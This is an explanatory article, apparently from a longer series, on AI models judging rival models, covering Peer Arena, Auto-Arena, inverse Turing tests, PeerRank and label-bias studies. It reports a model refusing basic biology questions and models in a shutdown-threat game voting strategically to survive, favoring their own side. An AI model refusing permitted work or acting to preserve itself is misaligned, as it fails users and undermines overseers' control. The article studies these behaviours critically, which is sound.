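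These self-descriptions became fixed roles. In the second round, gpt-oss-120b sketched a system that would send each request to the most suitable model. The participants kept adding parts to it for the rest of the game, including a shared hub, a test harness and public dashboards. GPT-5.1 argued that the best single model would be the "most corrigible" one, meaning the most willing to accept correction, and a round later that it would be the one "most oriented around its own obsolescence". Grok 4 ended all five of its turns by asking MiniMax M2 to describe its own strengths, and MiniMax M2 did so each time.

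None of the 25 turns contained a problem to solve. The models made factual claims that went unchallenged. gpt-oss-120b wrote that anyone could inspect its "code, data, and model weights", although OpenAI released the weights without the training data. It also offered to provide benchmarks for the imaginary system, with MiniMax M2 handling 80% of routine queries.

The one conspicuous error came in the fourth round, when Claude 3 Opus ran far past the length limit, wrote replies on behalf of the other four models, and then answered them. gpt-oss-120b, which spoke next, expressed gratitude for "the depth and sincerity each of us has brought". No model mentioned the error in the rest of the game, although a judge looking for signs of ability could hardly have missed it.

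gpt-oss-120b won with three votes: its own, GPT-5.1's and MiniMax M2's. Claude 3 Opus and Grok 4 voted for themselves. Without self-votes the result is two votes to none, so gpt-oss-120b still wins, but one of the two came from a model by the same company. According to Limitless, GPT-5.1 also gave votes to other OpenAI models in the games where it didn't vote for itself. Only MiniMax M2's vote came from outside OpenAI.

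During the game, all four of GPT-5.1's rivals described it as the model for advanced or complex reasoning, but none of them voted for it, so the votes can't have expressed their opinion of who reasoned best. A ranking of intelligence based on the votes would put gpt-oss-120b above GPT-5.1, an order none of the voters had suggested. Other games may have gone differently, but the podcast's hosts also concluded that Peer Arena tests persuasion, not intelligence.

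A reputation for strength can even count against a model when the vote is about which model to remove. In Opper's *AI Roundtable Debate*, six models argued and then voted one out, and ChatGPT lost with three votes. Sonar Pro voted against it partly because it was the "generic dominant player", and argued for keeping Grok because of its humor and its connection to the social network X. In a second Opper debate, all six models voted to eliminate GPT, including GPT-5.4 itself. Better evidence about GPT-5.4's reasoning than the tally is the mistake behind its vote. It switched in the final round because joining "the largest bloc" was the clearest path to survival, apparently without noticing that the bloc was voting against GPT.

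### A debate with questions in it

In *Auto-Arena*, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2024) also had models talk to each other before a vote, but they built the conversation around problems. The final version appeared at the 2025 conference of the Association for Computational Linguistics.

First, a language model called the *examiner* writes the questions. It receives a sample question and instructions to write varied, difficult ones in eight categories, including math, coding, writing and role-play. Candidates are less likely to have seen the answers to new questions in training. The examiner also competes in the tournament, so the researchers don't tell it that it will take part. They also let it ask questions it can't solve, because limiting it to those it can solve might favor its own strengths.

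Two candidates then debate each question in what the researchers call a *peer battle*, which has three rounds:

1. Candidate A answers the examiner's question. Candidate B criticizes the answer and asks a follow-up question aimed at a weakness, which A answers.
2. The candidates switch roles, so B answers the examiner's question and A does the criticizing and asking.
3. A criticizes B's earlier answers and asks another follow-up. B answers it, criticizes A in turn and asks a last question, which A answers.

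By the end, each candidate has given three answers, made two criticisms and asked two follow-up questions. Both can see the whole exchange, and each can write private notes to plan its strategy. The researchers randomize which candidate goes first to limit position bias, and they cut off any turn that exceeds the maximum length to limit verbosity bias.

Finally, a committee of five judge models reads the debate. These are the highest-ranked models at that point in the tournament, excluding the two candidates and any model from the same family as either. Each judge gives its reasons and picks a winner or declares a tie. The judges then read one another's verdicts and can revise their own before the majority decides. For math, coding and reasoning questions, the best-performing judge writes a reference answer for the others to use.

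One battle shows why follow-up questions can help. The examiner asked how many ways there are to arrange the letters of LETTER, and Yi-34B-Chat got it wrong. Claude 3 Haiku pointed out errors in counting the repeated letters and calculating the factorials, then asked about BANANA. Yi miscalculated the factorials again.

The correct answer for LETTER is 6!/(2! × 2!) = 180 arrangements, because its six letters include two E's and two T's. BANANA has three A's and two N's, so the correct answer is 6!/(3! × 2!) = 60. The first wrong answer might have been a slip, but a second of the same kind suggests that Yi couldn't do the calculation reliably.

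### How much the debate added

Zhao and colleagues ranked nine models this way and later added six more. They compared the rankings with human votes on Chatbot Arena, using a rank correlation in which 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. They did the same for several existing tests, including GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, and Arena-Hard, a set of difficult user queries with GPT-4-Turbo as the judge.

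| Test | Correlation with human votes, 9 models | Correlation with human votes, 15 models |
|---|---|---|
| GPQA | 0.37 | 0.63 |
| MMLU | 0.56 | 0.46 |
| MT-Bench | 0.83 | 0.89 |
| Arena-Hard | 0.86 | 0.45 |
| Auto-Arena | 0.92 | 0.92 |

Auto-Arena came closest to the human ranking both times. But Arena-Hard's drop from 0.86 to 0.45 shows how much these correlations can depend on which models are in the sample.

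To find out what the peer battles contributed, the researchers had the committee judge only the two candidates' first answers. With nine models, the correlation fell from 0.917 to 0.867. The formula for rank correlation makes it easier to see how large this difference is:

ρ = 1 − 6Σd² / (n(n² − 1))

Here n is the number of models, d is the difference between a model's two ranks, and Σd² is the sum of the squares of those differences. For nine models, n(n² − 1) is 720, so the correlations correspond to Σd² values of 10 with the battles and 16 without them. Swapping two correctly placed neighboring models adds 2 to Σd², so the battles improved the ranking by the equivalent of three such swaps.

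That is a modest gain, and with nine models it could easily be chance. Most of the agreement with human voters was already there when the judges saw only the first answers.

The committee's discussion made a similar difference. Without it, the correlation was 0.883, equivalent to two more swaps. Discussion also raised the probability of two judges agreeing from 53% to 64%, close to the 67% for human annotators on MT-Bench. Higher agreement makes the verdicts more reliable but not necessarily more accurate, since judges who have read each other's verdicts will probably agree more either way.

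A longer debate can also introduce new problems. In a battle about an infinite series, Claude 3 Haiku and GPT-4-Turbo both gave correct answers, and judges who saw only those answers called it a tie. After the full debate, they preferred GPT-4-Turbo, which explained the theory in more detail. Zhao and colleagues think the debate revealed a real difference in ability. They may be right, but judges who like elaborate explanations would have reached the same verdict.

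In a role-play battle, Claude 3 Haiku began with a plain answer, while Command R+ answered in character. Haiku then copied Command R+'s approach. The researchers present this as a sign that models can learn from opponents. It also means that evaluators could no longer tell from Haiku's later answers what it could do unaided.

### Agreement with whom?

Zhao and colleagues treat Chatbot Arena scores as a trustworthy indicator of both human preferences and general capability. The scores are a reasonable indicator of preferences, although LMSYS itself describes human preferences as noisy. Their use as a measure of capability is doubtful, since a vote records only a preference. Zhao and colleagues themselves point out that most questions on the site are simple, in English and limited to one round. Long debates about difficult questions would ideally measure something that those votes miss, yet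 the researchers judge their evaluation by how closely its results match the votes.

The low correlations for MMLU and GPQA raise the same problem. Both tests have known answers, so they measure capability more directly than a vote does. Zhao and colleagues attribute the mismatch mostly to the weaknesses of fixed exams, which can't assess open-ended answers and may leak into training text. But if visitors reward qualities the exams don't measure, the 0.92 correlation with their votes implies that Auto-Arena rewards those qualities too. A comparison of 15 models can't show which explanation is right.

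A more direct test would compare the committee's verdicts on the math and coding battles with answers known in advance. Auto-Arena's reference answers wouldn't work for this because a judge model writes them. Until someone runs that test, it is safest to treat Auto-Arena's ranking as a good, cheap prediction of which models people will like.

### What a conversation has to contain

Even so, an Auto-Arena debate contains evidence about capability that the recorded Peer Arena game almost entirely lacks. A turn in a conversation can help distinguish a strong model from a weak one only if the two would probably have responded differently.

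Suppose a strong model answers the BANANA question correctly 95% of the time and a weak one 30% of the time. A correct answer is about three times as likely to come from the strong model (0.95/0.30), and a wrong answer is 14 times as likely to come from the weak one (0.70/0.05). But if both models almost always praise transparency and human oversight when asked why they deserve to survive, the ratio for that answer is close to 1, and a judge who hears 25 such turns learns almost nothing about their ability.

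The conversation therefore needs tasks that a participant can fail, and someone has to look for the failure. Four other models could see the dialogue that Claude 3 Opus invented, but it had no visible effect because the game had turned into an exchange of compliments. Auto-Arena gives each candidate a reason to find the other's mistakes and a turn to point them out. This helps only when the opponent or the committee can recognize a mistake, and a confident but wrong criticism could hurt a candidate as much as a correct one.

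The voters' incentives also matter. In Peer Arena, every voter is also a contestant and is told it will be shut down if it loses. Auto-Arena's judges don't compete in the battle they judge, and models related to the candidates can't be judges. The judges also receive criteria, including helpfulness, relevance and accuracy. Helpfulness isn't the same as capability, but these criteria are still a better guide than none.

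When the candidates write the follow-up questions, they can't be compared as directly as models that answer the same exam, because each faces different questions and the one with the cleverer opponent faces harder ones. Zhao and colleagues count it as an advantage that a good first answer doesn't guarantee a win, since the debate also tests strategy and criticism. But a model could win by attacking its opponent well without being better at solving problems, so an evaluator interested in problem-solving would have to separate the two skills.

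Small changes would make a game like Peer Arena more informative. The models could spend the first rounds setting each other problems with known answers, then vote on which rival would do best on a new set. Oddbit could then give the models that set and check the votes against the results.

### Three out of 98

In a different kind of test, which made the news in October 2026, models had a conversation and then judged whether the other participant was a human or an AI. Agarwal (2026), in *AI chatbots are so good at pretending to be human*, reported that seven chatbots had identified only three AI participants across 98 tests. This result is not enough to conclude that models have no idea whom they are talking to, or that their opinions of each other are worthless.

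The study behind the report, *When machines judge humanness*, used seven models as judges, including ChatGPT 4.5, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Grok 3. Each could ask a hidden participant up to ten questions before giving its verdict. Of the 238 tests, 98 had an AI participant. Müller (2026), in the German news report *KI scheitert am umgekehrten Turing-Test*, adds that the human participants were 20 members of the research group, which accounts for the other 140 tests if each of them faced all seven judges.

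The AI participants had instructions to pass as human. Half of the 98 tests seem to have used a minimal version, which told the model to hide that it was an AI and to sound human. The other half used a detailed version that asked for a consistent personality, short and varied replies and occasional small language mistakes. According to Müller, the judges caught 6.1% (three out of 49) of the participants with the minimal instructions and none of those with the detailed ones.

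Flipping a coin would have caught about 49 of the 98, but these judges thought nearly everyone was human. On average, they gave the human participants a 78% chance of being human and the AI participants 88%, a difference too large to attribute to chance. They had evidently noticed some difference between people and models but interpreted it backwards.

The judges' choice of questions may have contributed. They asked most often about feelings, memories and behavior, and most often justified their verdicts by how authentic the participant's personality seemed or how credible its emotions were. A model playing a person can easily invent a childhood memory, and the judge can't check it. In the few cases where the judges caught an AI, the main clue was that its answers were unusually structured and uniform.

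The study is good evidence that these seven models couldn't identify a model that was trying to pass as human when they were free to choose their own questions. It doesn't test whether they can tell a capable model from a weak one. An AI participant's task was to pass as human, so each one that fooled its judge had done its task well.

The judges were also models from early 2025, well over a year old when the results made the news. Hager, Rathi and colleagues (2026) tested newer models in *Inverse Turing Bench*, using 557 pairs of written conversations. In each pair, a human questioner had talked to a person in one conversation and an AI in the other, and the judge had to say which was which. Claude Opus 4.6 was right 78% of the time and GPT-5.5 76%, compared with only 55% for the original questioners. The task is easier in one respect, because a judge that must choose between the two can't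 call both human. Hager and colleagues also caution that the newer judges may have seen text from the older AI participants during training.

The newer judges were still much less accurate when the AI participant was told to act like an introverted, nerdy college student. Claude Opus 4.6's accuracy fell from 96% to 59%, and GPT-5.5's fell from 93% to 58%. People did worse, at 40%, so they usually mistook the AI for the human. Longer conversations weren't consistently easier to judge.

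GPTZero was the most accurate judge overall, at 89%. It is a commercial detector that relies on statistical patterns in the text and cannot assess whether an answer is intelligent. It had trouble only with Eliza, a simple chatbot from the 1960s that replies by rearranging the user's words. GPTZero was right about Eliza 59% of the time, while Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.5 were right every time.

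## Twelve models grade each other's answers with names hidden

The best evidence that models can judge their rivals comes from a test simpler than a debate, in which every model answers the same written questions and the others grade the answers without seeing who wrote them. The researchers have an answer key for some of the questions.

Margalit, Avram and colleagues (2026) built such a system around 12 commercial models in *PeerRank*, which they have since renamed Agents-as-Peers. Most of them work at Caura.ai, an Israeli company that sells software for AI agents, and the rest at Ben-Gurion University. The models included GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5, Gemini 3 Pro, Grok 4.1 Fast and Mistral Large. In the main experiment, no person wrote a question, supplied an answer or gave a grade.

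### From 420 questions to a peer score

Each model first writes 35 questions in five categories: factual knowledge, reasoning, current events, creative tasks and practical how-to. The researchers use all 420 without removing duplicates or weak questions.

Every model then answers every question in at most 200 words. For current-events questions, one search tool provides web snippets to all the models. The models get no web results for the other four categories.

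Finally, every model grades all the answers to each question from 1 to 10, including its own. The judges have no web access. They are instructed to put correctness ahead of eloquence, not to guess who wrote each answer, and to penalize unsupported details stated with confidence. Excluding self-grades, a complete round contains 12 × 11 × 420 = 55,440 peer judgments.

The models go through this grading three times, under different conditions.

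| Condition | Order of the answers | Names |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | Random | Hidden |
| Names visible | Random | Visible |
| Fixed order | Always the same | Hidden |

If s(i, j, q) is the grade that judge i gives to model j's answer to question q, the main measures are:

- **Peer score**, P(j): the average of s(i, j, q) over all questions and all judges except j itself. The final ranking uses the baseline condition.
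- **Self gap**: the average grade that j gives its own answers, minus P(j).
- **Identity effect**: j's peer score with names visible, minus its peer score with names hidden.

Suppose a model's rivals give it 8.2 on average when they can't see its name and 8.4 when they can, while it gives itself 8.7. Its identity effect is 0.2 and its self gap is 0.5. The identity effect is fairly easy to interpret, because the answers are the same in both conditions. Margalit and colleagues found that the more recognizable models scored higher when their names were visible, although experiments that swap the names on a single answer test this more directly. The self gap is harder to interpret, because a model that is generous to everyone will have a positive self gap without favoring itself.

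### Order, severity and agreement

Claude Opus 4.5 finished first, narrowly ahead of GPT-5.2, according to the company's press release, *Caura.ai Introduces PeerRank* (2026). Models from different companies were mixed together in the ranking. On average, models scored only 0.04 points higher on their own questions than on other models' questions, but Gemini 3 Pro scored 0.41 points higher and Grok scored 0.47 points lower.

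The order of the answers mattered more. In the fixed-order condition, the answer in the first slot gained 0.39 points over the baseline, while the one in the ninth slot lost 0.12. The same model always occupied the first slot, and another might have gained more or less there, so the result isn't a clean measure of position bias. Still, the effect is large compared with the gap between some models. GPT-5.2 averaged about 8.66 and Mistral Large about 8.34, as calculated from the study's figures, so a gain of 0.39 would lift Mistral Large past GPT-5.2.

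Higher-ranked models also tended to give lower grades, with a correlation of −0.685 between a model's peer score and the average grade it gave others. Part of this pattern is arithmetic. Models did not grade their own answers, so the best model graded a slightly weaker set of answers than any other model did. The correlation alone therefore doesn't show that better models have higher standards.

Since every judge grades every rival, one might expect severity to cancel out. It mostly does. Suppose judge i adds a constant b(i) to all its grades, and let K be the number of models, B the sum of all the constants, and T(j) the score that j would get from judges with no such habits. Then

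P(j) = T(j) + (B − b(j)) / (K − 1)

B is the same for every model, so only −b(j)/(K − 1) distorts the comparison between models. A generous judge lowers its own relative standing because it raises its rivals' scores but not its own. With 12 models, a judge that is one point too generous falls only 0.09 points behind where it should be. The penalty is larger in a smaller group.

Caura.ai's blog post *Opus 5 won. Fable 5 forfeited* (2026) reports a rerun from July 2026 in which this could have changed a ranking. Five newer models wrote and answered 100 questions. GPT-5.6 gave its rivals' answers 8.29 on average, and the published figures imply that the other judges gave the same answers about 7.83. Spread over four judges, the extra 0.46 added nearly 0.12 to each rival's score and nothing to GPT-5.6's own. It finished 0.13 behind Claude Fable 5. (A full correction would also need Fable's severity,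 which works the same way.)

GPT-5.6 also had a self gap of 1.32 in that run, even with the names hidden. General leniency accounts for about 0.46 of it. The remaining 0.86 may be favoritism, or GPT-5.6 may have been right about some answers that its rivals undervalued.

On average, two judges' grades in the 12-model study had a correlation of 0.609, which is moderate agreement. This figure can't be used in Kohli's formula for the effective number of judges, which needs the correlation between *errors*, because judges also agree when they all recognize good answers. The July blog post mistakes agreement for shared error when it treats Claude Opus 5, Kimi K3 and Claude Fable 5, whose grades had correlations of 0.85 to 0.88, as a single opinion. The three might share a bias, or they might all be grading well, and finding out which requires ground truth.

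### Checking the grades against answer keys

Margalit and colleagues therefore repeated the blind grading on two public tests. TruthfulQA contains questions on topics about which people often hold false beliefs. The models answered 264 of its multiple-choice questions, each time picking an option and defending it in two or three sentences. GSM8K consists of grade-school math word problems, and the researchers used the 611 they classed as medium or hard. For both tests, they could calculate each model's accuracy without a judge and compare it with the model's peer score.

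| Test | Correlation between peer score and accuracy | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA | 0.904 | 0.881 |
| GSM8K | 0.873 | 0.763 |

These correlations are high. Without seeing names or an answer key, the judges generally gave higher grades to the models that got more answers right. Models' opinions of one another are therefore unlikely to be just noise or brand loyalty.

The correlations are somewhat uncertain because each is based on only 12 models. A standard 95% interval for the TruthfulQA correlation runs from about 0.69 to 0.97, so the relationship is almost certainly real but could be noticeably weaker than the measured 0.904.

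A harder problem is that more accurate models usually write better too. Judges who couldn't tell right answers from wrong ones might still give these models higher grades because they liked clear and careful explanations. A correlation between model averages can't rule this out, so the test has to compare the grades of correct and incorrect answers from the same model.

Self-grades did much worse. Their correlation with accuracy on TruthfulQA was 0.538, and *Caura.ai Introduces PeerRank* concluded that models "cannot reliably judge their own quality". But the comparison favors peer grades, because a peer score averages 11 judges, whose quirks partly cancel out, while a self-score comes from one. The 12 self-scores also come from 12 different judges, each with its own severity. If a strict model gave its own work a 7 and a lenient one gave its own a 9, the difference might reflect their standards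 more than their answers. With only 12 models, the interval around 0.538 is also wide, from slightly below zero to about 0.85. The advice to leave out self-grades is sound, but the experiment doesn't establish that a model is worse at judging its own answer than a single rival would be.

### Questions without an answer key

TruthfulQA and GSM8K are both from 2021, and the models may well have seen the questions and answers in training. Even if they hadn't, most of these judges could solve most of the problems. On the hard GSM8K questions, the models' error rates averaged only 6% to 8%. A judge that already knows the answer can easily grade a response by comparing it with its own. These two tests include few cases in which a weak judge grades a strong model on a problem the judge can't solve.

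The researchers compared the 420 questions the models wrote with three public tests and found only one word-for-word match, "What is the largest desert in the world?" But the questions aren't especially original. A human annotator found that six models had written the same puzzle about five machines making five widgets, and five had asked for the capital of Australia. Merging duplicates and paraphrases left 346 distinct tasks. Most of the repetition was in reasoning and factual knowledge, where the models also got high grades and the judges mostly agreed, so questions like these do little to separate strong models.

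Questions about current events separated the models more, but the grades on these questions are the hardest to trust. They had the lowest scores and the most disagreement. Margalit and colleagues suggest that the disagreement came from conflicting search results or invented facts in the answers. The judges may also have contributed, because the answering models had fresh web results while the judges had only their training text and an instruction to penalize unsupported names and dates. A judge could therefore mark down a true statement about recent news as a fabrication. The annotator also found that only 35 of the 77 current-events questions had a definite answer and required a search. Nineteen concerned events from 2023 or 2024, which the models could have known from training, and 23 were open-ended.

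Creative and other open-ended tasks usually have no answer key. Margalit and colleagues acknowledge that a group of models could converge on preferences that don't track correctness, so they turned to the benchmarks. But the high correlations on TruthfulQA and GSM8K can't rule this out for poems or practical advice.

Models can also correlate highly with one another and still judge individual answers poorly. In AICET's *LLM-As-a-Judge Bias*, a study from the National University of Singapore, 14 models judged one another's feedback on 366 faulty student programs. They recognized more than 96% of the correct feedback but caught less than 25% of the incorrect feedback.

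Judges like that could still rank models in the right order. A judge that approves 96% of correct answers and 75% of wrong ones would approve about 94% of the answers from a hypothetical model that is right 90% of the time, and about 88% from one that is right 60% of the time. A user could therefore rely on this judge to pick the better of two very unequal models, but not to check a particular answer, because it approves three out of four wrong ones.

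### A correlation of 0.99 with the wrong winner

People mostly ask models to compare close rivals, where a high correlation is least informative. Suppose seven models have true scores of 50, 60, 70, 80, 90, 92 and 94. The judges score the first four exactly right but reverse the top three, so the best model receives 90 and the third-best receives 94.

| Model | True score | Judges' score |
|---|---|---|
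| A | 50 | 50 |
| B | 60 | 60 |
| C | 70 | 70 |
| D | 80 | 80 |
| E | 90 | 94 |
| F | 92 | 92 |
| G | 94 | 90 |

Because the two columns contain the same numbers in a different order, the correlation simplifies to

r = 1 − Σd² / (2Σ(x − m)²)

where d is the difference between a model's two scores, x is its true score and m is the average true score, about 76.6. Only E and G have the wrong score, each by 4 points, so Σd² is 32. The squared distances from the average add up to about 1,758. The correlation is therefore 1 − 32/3,516, or 0.99.

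The judges picked the wrong winner, and their scores put the top three models, E, F and G, in reverse order (a correlation of −1). This barely affects the overall correlation, which depends mostly on the large gaps between the weak and strong models. Adding a few very weak models to the test would raise the overall correlation further without making the judges any better at choosing between E, F and G.

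Rank correlation is more sensitive to this kind of error, but still not very sensitive. It is 0.86 in the example and was 0.763 for the 12 models on GSM8K. If judges had ranked the six weakest models correctly and the six strongest in reverse order, it would have been 0.755. Nothing suggests that this happened, but something like it would be consistent with the published figure.

Even scoring against the answer key can't always show which of the top models is better. A score of 95% on 611 math problems has a margin of error of about 1.7 percentage points either way, so a one-point gap between two leaders could be due to chance.

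Caura.ai's reruns show how much the order of close rivals can change between runs. Its blog post *Claude Fable 5 beat everyone and lost* (2026) describes an earlier run from the same month, which used four of the five models and 80 questions.

| Model | Peer score, four-model run | Peer score, five-model run |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | Not included | 8.87 |
| Kimi K3 | 8.39 | 8.17 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 8.38 | 8.11 |
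| GPT-5.6 | 8.52 | 7.98 |
| Grok 4.5 | 7.13 | 6.64 |

GPT-5.6 fell from first to fourth between the two runs, behind a newcomer and two models it had beaten in the first. The second run used different questions and had a new judge, so the drop doesn't imply that any model changed. Grok 4.5 came last both times, by more than a point. These runs reasonably suggest that the judges considered Grok 4.5 the weakest of the group, but they don't indicate whether GPT-5.6 is better than Kimi K3.

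The same grades can produce different rankings depending on how researchers combine them. In the 12-model study, Margalit and colleagues averaged the grades and also converted them into about 254,000 head-to-head results to calculate Elo ratings. They describe the two rankings as essentially the same, but the rank correlation was only 0.755, which is what one would get if a typical model moved by more than two places.

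The two methods can disagree because a few very low grades pull down a model's average but add only a few head-to-head losses. This happened in a ten-model run that the company describes in *Fable 5 out-fights every rival on the board* (2026). Claude Fable 5 won 67.1% of its comparisons, more than any other model, but came third by average grade, with 8.35 against 8.48 for Claude Opus 4.8. Six of its 200 answers were blank, and the judges gave blanks about 1 out of 10. Without those six, its average would be about 8.58, which would put it first.

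The company had traced similar blanks in the previous run to refusals of basic biology questions, such as how mitosis differs from meiosis. The low grades are fair as a measure of how useful the model is to someone asking about biology. But they don't show whether it knows what mitosis is, so its third place is a misleading measure of its intelligence.

### Karpathy's council

In November 2025, Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI and former head of AI at Tesla, released LLM Council, a small program that has models review each other's answers while the user waits. He wrote it over a weekend, mostly with AI assistance, to use while reading books.

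VentureBeat describes three stages. GPT-5.1, Gemini 3 Pro, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Grok 4 each answer the user's question. Each model then evaluates the others' answers, with names hidden, for accuracy and insight. A "chairman", which was Gemini 3 in the original setup, receives the answers and the rankings and writes a final reply.

Karpathy had models grade each other's answers on book chapters and remarked that they were often "surprisingly willing" to rate another model's answer above their own. They consistently praised GPT-5.1 as the most insightful and ranked Claude last. Karpathy himself found GPT-5.1 "too wordy" and preferred Gemini's more condensed answers.

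It isn't clear whether Karpathy or the judges were right, because a book chapter has no answer key and Karpathy is one reader who prefers brevity. GPT-5.1 may have noticed more in the text and written at greater length than he wanted, or the judges may have mistaken length for insight. Hiding the names doesn't prevent that mistake, since a judge can still see how long an answer is.

AutoBench, a ranking in which 21 models judged 33, also put GPT-5.1 first and Gemini 3 Pro third, although by AutoBench's own account Gemini dominated almost every outside academic benchmark. The two panels' agreement on GPT-5.1 makes it less likely that the council's verdict was an accident of a few book chapters. But it doesn't show that the verdict is accurate, because both panels could share a preference that conflicts with Karpathy's judgment and the benchmark results.

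Claude's last place is even weaker evidence about Claude models in general. Two months later, Claude Opus 4.5 came first in the 12-model study. It was a different and larger Claude model, the questions were mostly not about books, and the 200-word limit made it harder to impress the graders with a wordy answer.

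## The same work under a different name

Hiding the candidates' names helps only if names affect scores. There was a hint of this in the 12-model study, but a more direct test is to have the same judge score the same work under two different names.

Researchers who have run this test agree that labels can change scores but disagree on how much and in which direction. The effect depends a lot on whether the label names a brand, such as "Claude", or identifies the work as the judge's own.

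### Thirty blog posts and three names

In *Quantifying Label-Induced Bias in Large Language Model Self- and Cross-Evaluations*, Saraf, Rezvani Boroujeni and colleagues (2025) had ChatGPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4 each write short blog posts for the same ten titles. Each model then voted for the best post under each title and rated all 30 posts from 0 to 10 for coherence, informativeness and conciseness.

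The models did this once without names, once with the true names and twice with false ones. In the first false round, Claude's posts carried ChatGPT's name, ChatGPT's carried Gemini's and Gemini's carried Claude's. The second false round rotated the names the other way. Claude's votes for its own posts changed as follows:

| Name on Claude's posts | Share of Claude's votes |
|---|---|
| None | 46.7% |
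| Claude | 60% |
| ChatGPT | 54.15% |
| Gemini | 18.48% |

Gemini's name reduced its posts' share of the vote just as much when Gemini was the judge. Gemini gave its own posts 45.3% of its votes when there were no names, 11.32% under its own name and 51.35% under Claude's. An evaluator who ran only the round with true names would have concluded that Gemini's posts were very poor, since Claude never voted for them and ChatGPT almost never did. Without names, those two judges still voted for Gemini's posts least often, but gave them between 7% and 12% of their votes.

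Reputation fits these results better than self-preference does, because Claude's name generally helped posts and Gemini's name generally hurt them, whichever model was judging. The fall from 60% to 18.48% looks like self-preference, as if Claude stopped supporting its posts once they no longer seemed to be its own, but the 54.15% figure is evidence against that. In that round, Claude mostly voted for its own posts, which carried ChatGPT's name. A judge that simply backed its own name would have voted for Gemini's posts, which carried Claude's. Saraf and colleagues describe the judges in this round as favoring work they believed to be their own, which doesn't fit their figures for Claude or Gemini.

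Models do seem to have absorbed such reputations. In *Know Thyself?*, Bai, Shrivastava and colleagues (2025) asked ten models to guess which model had written a text, and read the reasoning that some of them gave. Those models often treated GPT and Claude, and sometimes Gemini, as the top tier and linked good writing to those names. They also took "flash" or "mini" in a model's name as a sign of lower ability. This doesn't explain why Gemini's name did so badly in the blog test.

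The blog test can't isolate the effect of reputation, however, because all three names changed at once. When Claude's posts took Gemini's name, ChatGPT's posts took Claude's, so Claude's posts may have lost votes partly because a competing post looked better under its new name. "Claude" is also both a brand and, for one of the judges, its own name. The posts kept their original style and quality, so a judge could have recognized its own habits under a false name, or found one post so much better than the others that no name would have changed its vote.

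The votes also exaggerate the effect. False names moved votes by up to 50 percentage points but moved ratings by no more than 12 points out of 100, partly because a vote records only the winner. If a judge rates three posts 8.6, 8.5 and 8.3, a false name that lowers the first post's rating by 0.2 drops it to second place, and it loses that judge's vote. The test used only ten titles and gave no margins of error, so the exact percentages deserve little weight.

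### Choices instead of prose

In *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026) at the Korean university KAIST removed writing style as a factor by giving the judges nothing that a candidate had written. They started with a list of 200 one-sentence constraints for a story, each describing an event, a character, a setting or a style. Ten models each picked the 20 constraints they considered most useful for a single story, 30 times over. The same ten models then judged the 300 resulting sets of constraints, without any stories being written.

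Every sentence came from the shared list, so phrasing couldn't reveal the author. The models' choices were still recognizable. A simple classifier that compared each set with the sets most similar to it identified the right model 50.7% of the time, against 10% for guessing. A judge could therefore have favored its own kind of story even without seeing any of its own prose.

In the first experiment, the judges saw no labels. They scored each set three times, from 1 to 7, on originality, coherence, "tellability" (whether the story has a point worth telling) and "dimensionality" (whether its parts depend on one another). Seven of the ten judges gave their own sets a higher average than the other sets. The gap was 1.09 points for Kimi K2.6 and 0.86 for GPT-5.5. Grok 4.3 rated its own sets 0.67 points lower than the others.

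Kimi's gap looks like vanity until one checks the other judges, nearly all of whom also put Kimi's sets among the best. Chae and colleagues used a statistical model to separate the two explanations:

score = b₀ + b·own + J + M + S + e

b₀ is the overall average, b is the self-preference, and "own" is 1 when the judge picked the set itself and 0 otherwise. J is the judge's usual generosity, M is the usual quality of sets from the model that picked this one, S is the quality of this particular set, and e is whatever remains. If the overall average is 4.5, and a judge is half a point more generous than average and picks sets a point better than average, it should give its own sets about 6. If it does, its b is zero, even though it rates its own sets well above its rivals'.

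With all ten judges, b was 0.181. Chae and colleagues then excluded Llama 4 Maverick and Mistral Large 3, which had barely distinguished between sets. On every dimension, at least 81% of the two models' ratings fell on two neighboring scores. Without them, b fell to 0.003, with a 95% interval from −0.05 to 0.06.

A judge that gives almost every set a 5.5, including its own, can appear to favor itself. If the other judges rate its sets as weak, the formula predicts a score lower than 5.5 and counts the difference as self-preference.

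Dropping judges after seeing their scores can bias a result, so Chae and colleagues also kept all ten and let the size of the self-preference vary between judges. The average was still 0.181, but the interval widened to between −0.08 and 0.44. Self-preference varied widely between judges, with a standard deviation of 0.41. The experiment is good evidence against a *shared* self-preference in blind judging of this kind, but one judge could still favor its own sets while another marks its own down.

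### "Your own selection"

The second experiment added labels. For each judge, Chae and colleagues made 40 pairs, each matching one of the judge's own sets with a set from another model that it had scored almost the same when blind. The scores had to be within 0.25 points on average and within one point on each dimension. The judges then scored each set by itself, sometimes with a prompt calling it "your own selection" and sometimes with one attributing it to "another language model". The labels named no brand, so they carried no particular model's reputation.

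| True source of the set | Labeled as the judge's own | Labeled as another model's |
|---|---|---|
| The judge | 4.92 | 4.50 |
| Another model | 4.91 | 4.48 |

Changing the label moved the average by more than 0.4 points, while changing the true source moved it by 0.02 at most. The statistical model for this experiment has a term for each influence and one for the two combined:

score = b₀ + b₁·label + b₂·source + b₃·(label × source) + J + S + e

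The label is 1 when the prompt calls the set the judge's own, and the source is 1 when it really is. The estimates were 0.43 for b₁, 0.02 for b₂ and −0.01 for b₃, and only b₁ was distinguishable from zero. Added to the 4.48 in the bottom right of the table, they reproduce the other three averages. The last term, b₃, would be positive if a true "own" label raised scores more than a false one, so the judges showed no sign of detecting the false labels.

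Chae and colleagues chose pairs that each judge already scored alike, so the tiny effect of the true source mainly confirms that the matching worked and is not further evidence against self-preference.

All ten judges gave higher scores to sets labeled as their own than to sets labeled as another model's. Compared with their blind scores, six judges raised scores under the "own" label and lowered them under the other. Claude Opus 4.7 only raised scores for sets labeled as its own, by 0.28 points, and GPT-5.5 only lowered scores for sets labeled as another model's, by 0.34.

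The "own" prompt also told the judge that it had earlier picked these 20 constraints as the most useful, so a high score may partly reflect consistency with that supposed choice. The labels clearly changed the judges' scores, but a set of story constraints has no correct score, so nobody can tell whether 4.9 or 4.5 was more accurate.

Chae and colleagues repeated the test with 90 research proposals, which another model had first rewritten in a uniform style. Labeling a proposal as the judge's own raised its overall score by about 0.2 on a ten-point scale. The label also raised scores for novelty and excitement but lowered feasibility by 0.12, so the effect isn't just general favoritism. It is also smaller than the effect with the story constraints.

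### Relabeling the judge

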